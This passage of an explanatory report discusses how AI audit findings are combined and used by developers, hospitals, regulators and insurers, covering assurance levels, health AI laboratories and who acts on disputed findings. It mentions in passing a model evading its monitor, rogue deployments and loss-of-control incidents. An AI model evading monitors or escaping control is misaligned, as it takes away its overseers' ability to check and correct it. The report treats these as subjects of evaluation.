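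Reports are also harder to combine when an assessor's published conclusion relies on facts the report doesn't state, which Buck calls laundering. He doesn't mean the term as an insult, since this can be the only way for outsiders to learn anything from confidential evidence. But if two assessors rely on the same internal log to conclude that a monitor works, readers may count their reports as two independent confirmations.

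METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that an outside organization can combine findings about several companies into one judgement. METR examined four developers and reached an overall conclusion about rogue deployments, but Buck notes that it deliberately made the companies hard to compare. Companies probably share more when they know that nobody will rank them, but a buyer can't use the report to find out which company is safest.

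The International AI Safety Report combines evidence about general-purpose AI as a whole. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises the writers, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise research and don't recommend policies.

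They also don't vote on disputed questions. On loss of control over AI, for example, the report describes how widely experts differ over its likelihood and what they disagree about. This avoids the discursive dilemma and lets governments learn which questions remain open. But the report gives readers little help in deciding how much weight each view deserves, and it is too general and too infrequent to support a decision about one model. It works best as a starting point for risk models, to which evaluators can add results for a particular system.

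### Saying how much an audit can show

A report that finds no serious problem may rest on a week of testing through a public interface or on months of work inside the company. Readers could tell which from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. The four levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in an audit at the highest level.

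- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want this as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
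- **Level 3** would leave the auditor with fewer assumptions to take for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The levels would help most when somebody combines favourable reports. Three level 1 audits are not equivalent to a level 2 audit, because all three could rely on the same false statement from the company. The level matters less for an unfavourable finding, because a demonstrated failure is real however little access the auditor had.

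A single number can still mislead, because an audit might examine a company's security in depth and barely look at how its models behave. Brundage and colleagues address this partly by requiring reports to state the audit's scope as well as the level. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a monitoring system would expire when the company replaced the monitor.

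### What different users need

People use the same findings to make very different decisions. According to AISI's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A test can wait if none of its plausible results would change that step.

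Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators report only whether a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Evaluators would not decide which risks justify government action. Whoever is responsible for that decision would use the evaluators' findings as evidence.

| User | Typical decision | Findings it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release the model, delay it or add safeguards | Reproducible failures, their causes, and whether a fix worked |
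| Hospital | Use a tool on its own patients | Error rates on similar patients, and how staff respond to the tool |
| Regulator | Investigate, restrict or leave alone | The full record, including disputes and what nobody could check |
| Insurer | Offer cover, and at what price | How often failures occur, what they cost, and whether many clients could fail together |

Developers need the most technical detail. A report that a model "sometimes" evades its monitor is almost useless to an engineer, who needs the transcript and the settings. To decide whether to release the model, the company also needs to know which sub-claim of its safety case the failure undermines.

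For a hospital, a model's general ability matters less than the setting where it is used. A tool might detect 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, it raises 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so half its alarms are right. In a general hospital where 100 of 10,000 have it, the tool raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 8% are right and doctors may begin to ignore them. Even a perfect evaluation at the clinic could therefore give the general hospital the wrong idea of what to expect.

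Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to state which model version, users and setting it applies to, and which uses it excludes. A hospital would learn how a model performs in its own setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets. It would also have to contribute evidence, because only the hospital has records of what happened to its patients.

Regulators need access to evidence that others can't see. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the regulator or court the full report when a problem needs correcting, and giving the public a structured statement of the result and its limits. In their example of what happens without such access, Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete information in time. A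 regulator can avoid this by requiring access before a public body buys the system.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that leads to a claim. The expected number of claims is ten a year. If the failures are independent, a year with more than 20 claims would be very unusual. But if all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer could have no claims for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. Separate evaluations of the firms could all be accurate and still fail to reveal this risk, so the insurer also needs to know which models and suppliers its clients share.

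Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when they buy from frontier developers. Audits would then affect what a developer pays for insurance. A 2026 Connecticut law created another incentive by setting up a pilot in which approved organisations assess AI systems, and companies that pass can get evidentiary support in civil cases. Because a favourable assessment might help a company in court, it is especially important to state what the assessors left out.

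### The American plan for health AI laboratories

People in health care have already tried to organise shared evaluations of this kind. In the medical journal *JAMA* in late 2023, two federal officials and leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospital systems, technology companies and others, proposed a nationwide network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test products on data from varied groups of patients and share the results. A small hospital could then learn about a product that it lacked the staff to evaluate itself.

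The plan drew two main criticisms. One was about the coalition's independence, because its members included large technology companies and hospital systems that develop AI products. Republican members of Congress warned in 2024 that established companies could end up judging their smaller competitors. The other was that a good result in a laboratory doesn't guarantee that a tool will improve care where doctors use it. In *NEJM AI*, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues argued the same year for centres that would study whether tools improve care in practice.

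The national network did not develop as proposed. The federal officials gave up their seats on the coalition's board in 2024, and the health department under the Trump administration distanced itself from the group in 2025. By the end of that year, no federal rule required a hospital or seller to use such a laboratory. The coalition had meanwhile moved towards producing standard product descriptions and writing guidance for hospitals, some of it with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

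Both criticisms were fair. The coalition could have kept companies with competing products out of the laboratories' governance, but no change in governance would make one laboratory's result valid for every hospital. A laboratory could still do the work whose results transfer well to other hospitals, such as finding software faults and measuring performance across several groups of patients. Each hospital would then need only a smaller local check. For example, a hospital could run the tool from the earlier example for a few weeks without showing doctors its alarms, and count how many were right.

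### Who has to act

Evaluators who disagree about a risk often agree about what to do. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a harm costing $100 million, it is worth taking when the chance of the harm exceeds 1%. When one evaluator puts the chance at 2% and another at 20%, both estimates support the precaution, and the developer need not wait for them to agree. If the precaution cost $10 million, the threshold would be 10%, and the two estimates would lead to different decisions.

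When a disagreement matters, somebody needs the authority to settle it. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company respond to a finding and have the evaluator test any fix. A second group of qualified evaluators would consider technical disputes, and the record would show any that remained unresolved. This is a sensible way to find out who is right, but recording a dispute doesn't prevent a release.

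Governments could intervene, though perhaps only in extreme cases. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic proposed to Congress would have the government act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders. But evaluators who can't agree on whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree that it is imminent, so under such a rule models would usually be released when evaluators disagree.

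Governments can also take companies to court after an incident. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may change how companies behave in future, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

If a finding arrives after release, the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw the model, and a hospital can switch off a tool. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so evaluators should finish the most important tests before a developer releases a model for download. The developer of a closed model first has to check whether the finding still applies to the current version, and can temporarily limit the model's use if the check takes time.

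This works better if the parties agree on a default action before they know the results. Otherwise, the side that wants to keep a feature running can get its way by prolonging the argument. A contract could say, for example, that when a qualified evaluator reports a serious and reproducible failure, the developer must switch off the affected feature within 48 hours unless a named outside panel decides otherwise. The developer would sometimes have to switch off a feature because of a false alarm.
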